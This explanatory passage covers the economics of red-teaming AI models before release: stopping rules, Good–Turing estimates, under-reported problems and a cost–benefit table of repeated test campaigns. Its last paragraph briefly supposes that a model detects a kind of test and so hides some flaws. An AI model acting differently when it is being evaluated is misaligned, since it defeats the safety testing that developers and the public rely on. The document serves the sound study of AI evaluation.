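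Testers can stop when they no longer find anything new. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule of three to conversations with AI agents. If a developer can accept that up to 2% of future conversations will contain a situation it has not seen, it can stop after 150 conversations in a row with nothing new, with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. That confidence is only approximate if the developer checks after every conversation, and the count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

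Good–Turing estimation approximates the chance that the next trial will show something new by dividing the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of trials. If the example firm's testers made 1,000 attempts and saw 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the next attempt would have about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new kind. At $300 an attempt, each new kind of failure would cost about $25,000 to find, which the firm could compare with what a typical discovery is worth. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) uses the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning an algorithm that sorts data into groups, and warns that the estimate is unreliable in small samples and can lead people to stop too early.

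The discovery rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) uses the term "silence-induced false stability" for cases where new problems stop appearing because people have stopped reporting them. Red-teamers could likewise report fewer new problems if they were tired, used the same few methods or had learned that managers resent bad news before a launch.

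Under a value-of-information rule, which takes account of the stakes, a firm keeps testing as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. The table applies this rule to repeated campaigns at the example firm, counting everyone's losses. Each campaign has the original 60% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate, and the firm delays the release only once, however many campaigns raise an alarm.

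| Independent campaigns | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a false alarm in a sound release | Total gain to everyone | Gain from the last campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | $529m | $529m |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | $736m | $207m |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | $814m | $78m |
| 4 | 97% | 34% | $841m | $27m |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | $849m | $7m |

The firm should run three campaigns if each costs $30m, and four if each costs $10m. A sixth would not be worth running even if it were free, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the extra detection would save.

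The best number of campaigns changes if they share a blind spot. Suppose none of them can find 30% of flaws, perhaps because the model detects this kind of test. The first campaign still finds 60% of flaws, but the second is worth only $68m and the third about $3m. At $30m a campaign, the firm should then run two and spend the rest of the money on a different kind of test. If it counts only its own losses, it should run none, because every campaign costs more in delay than it saves.
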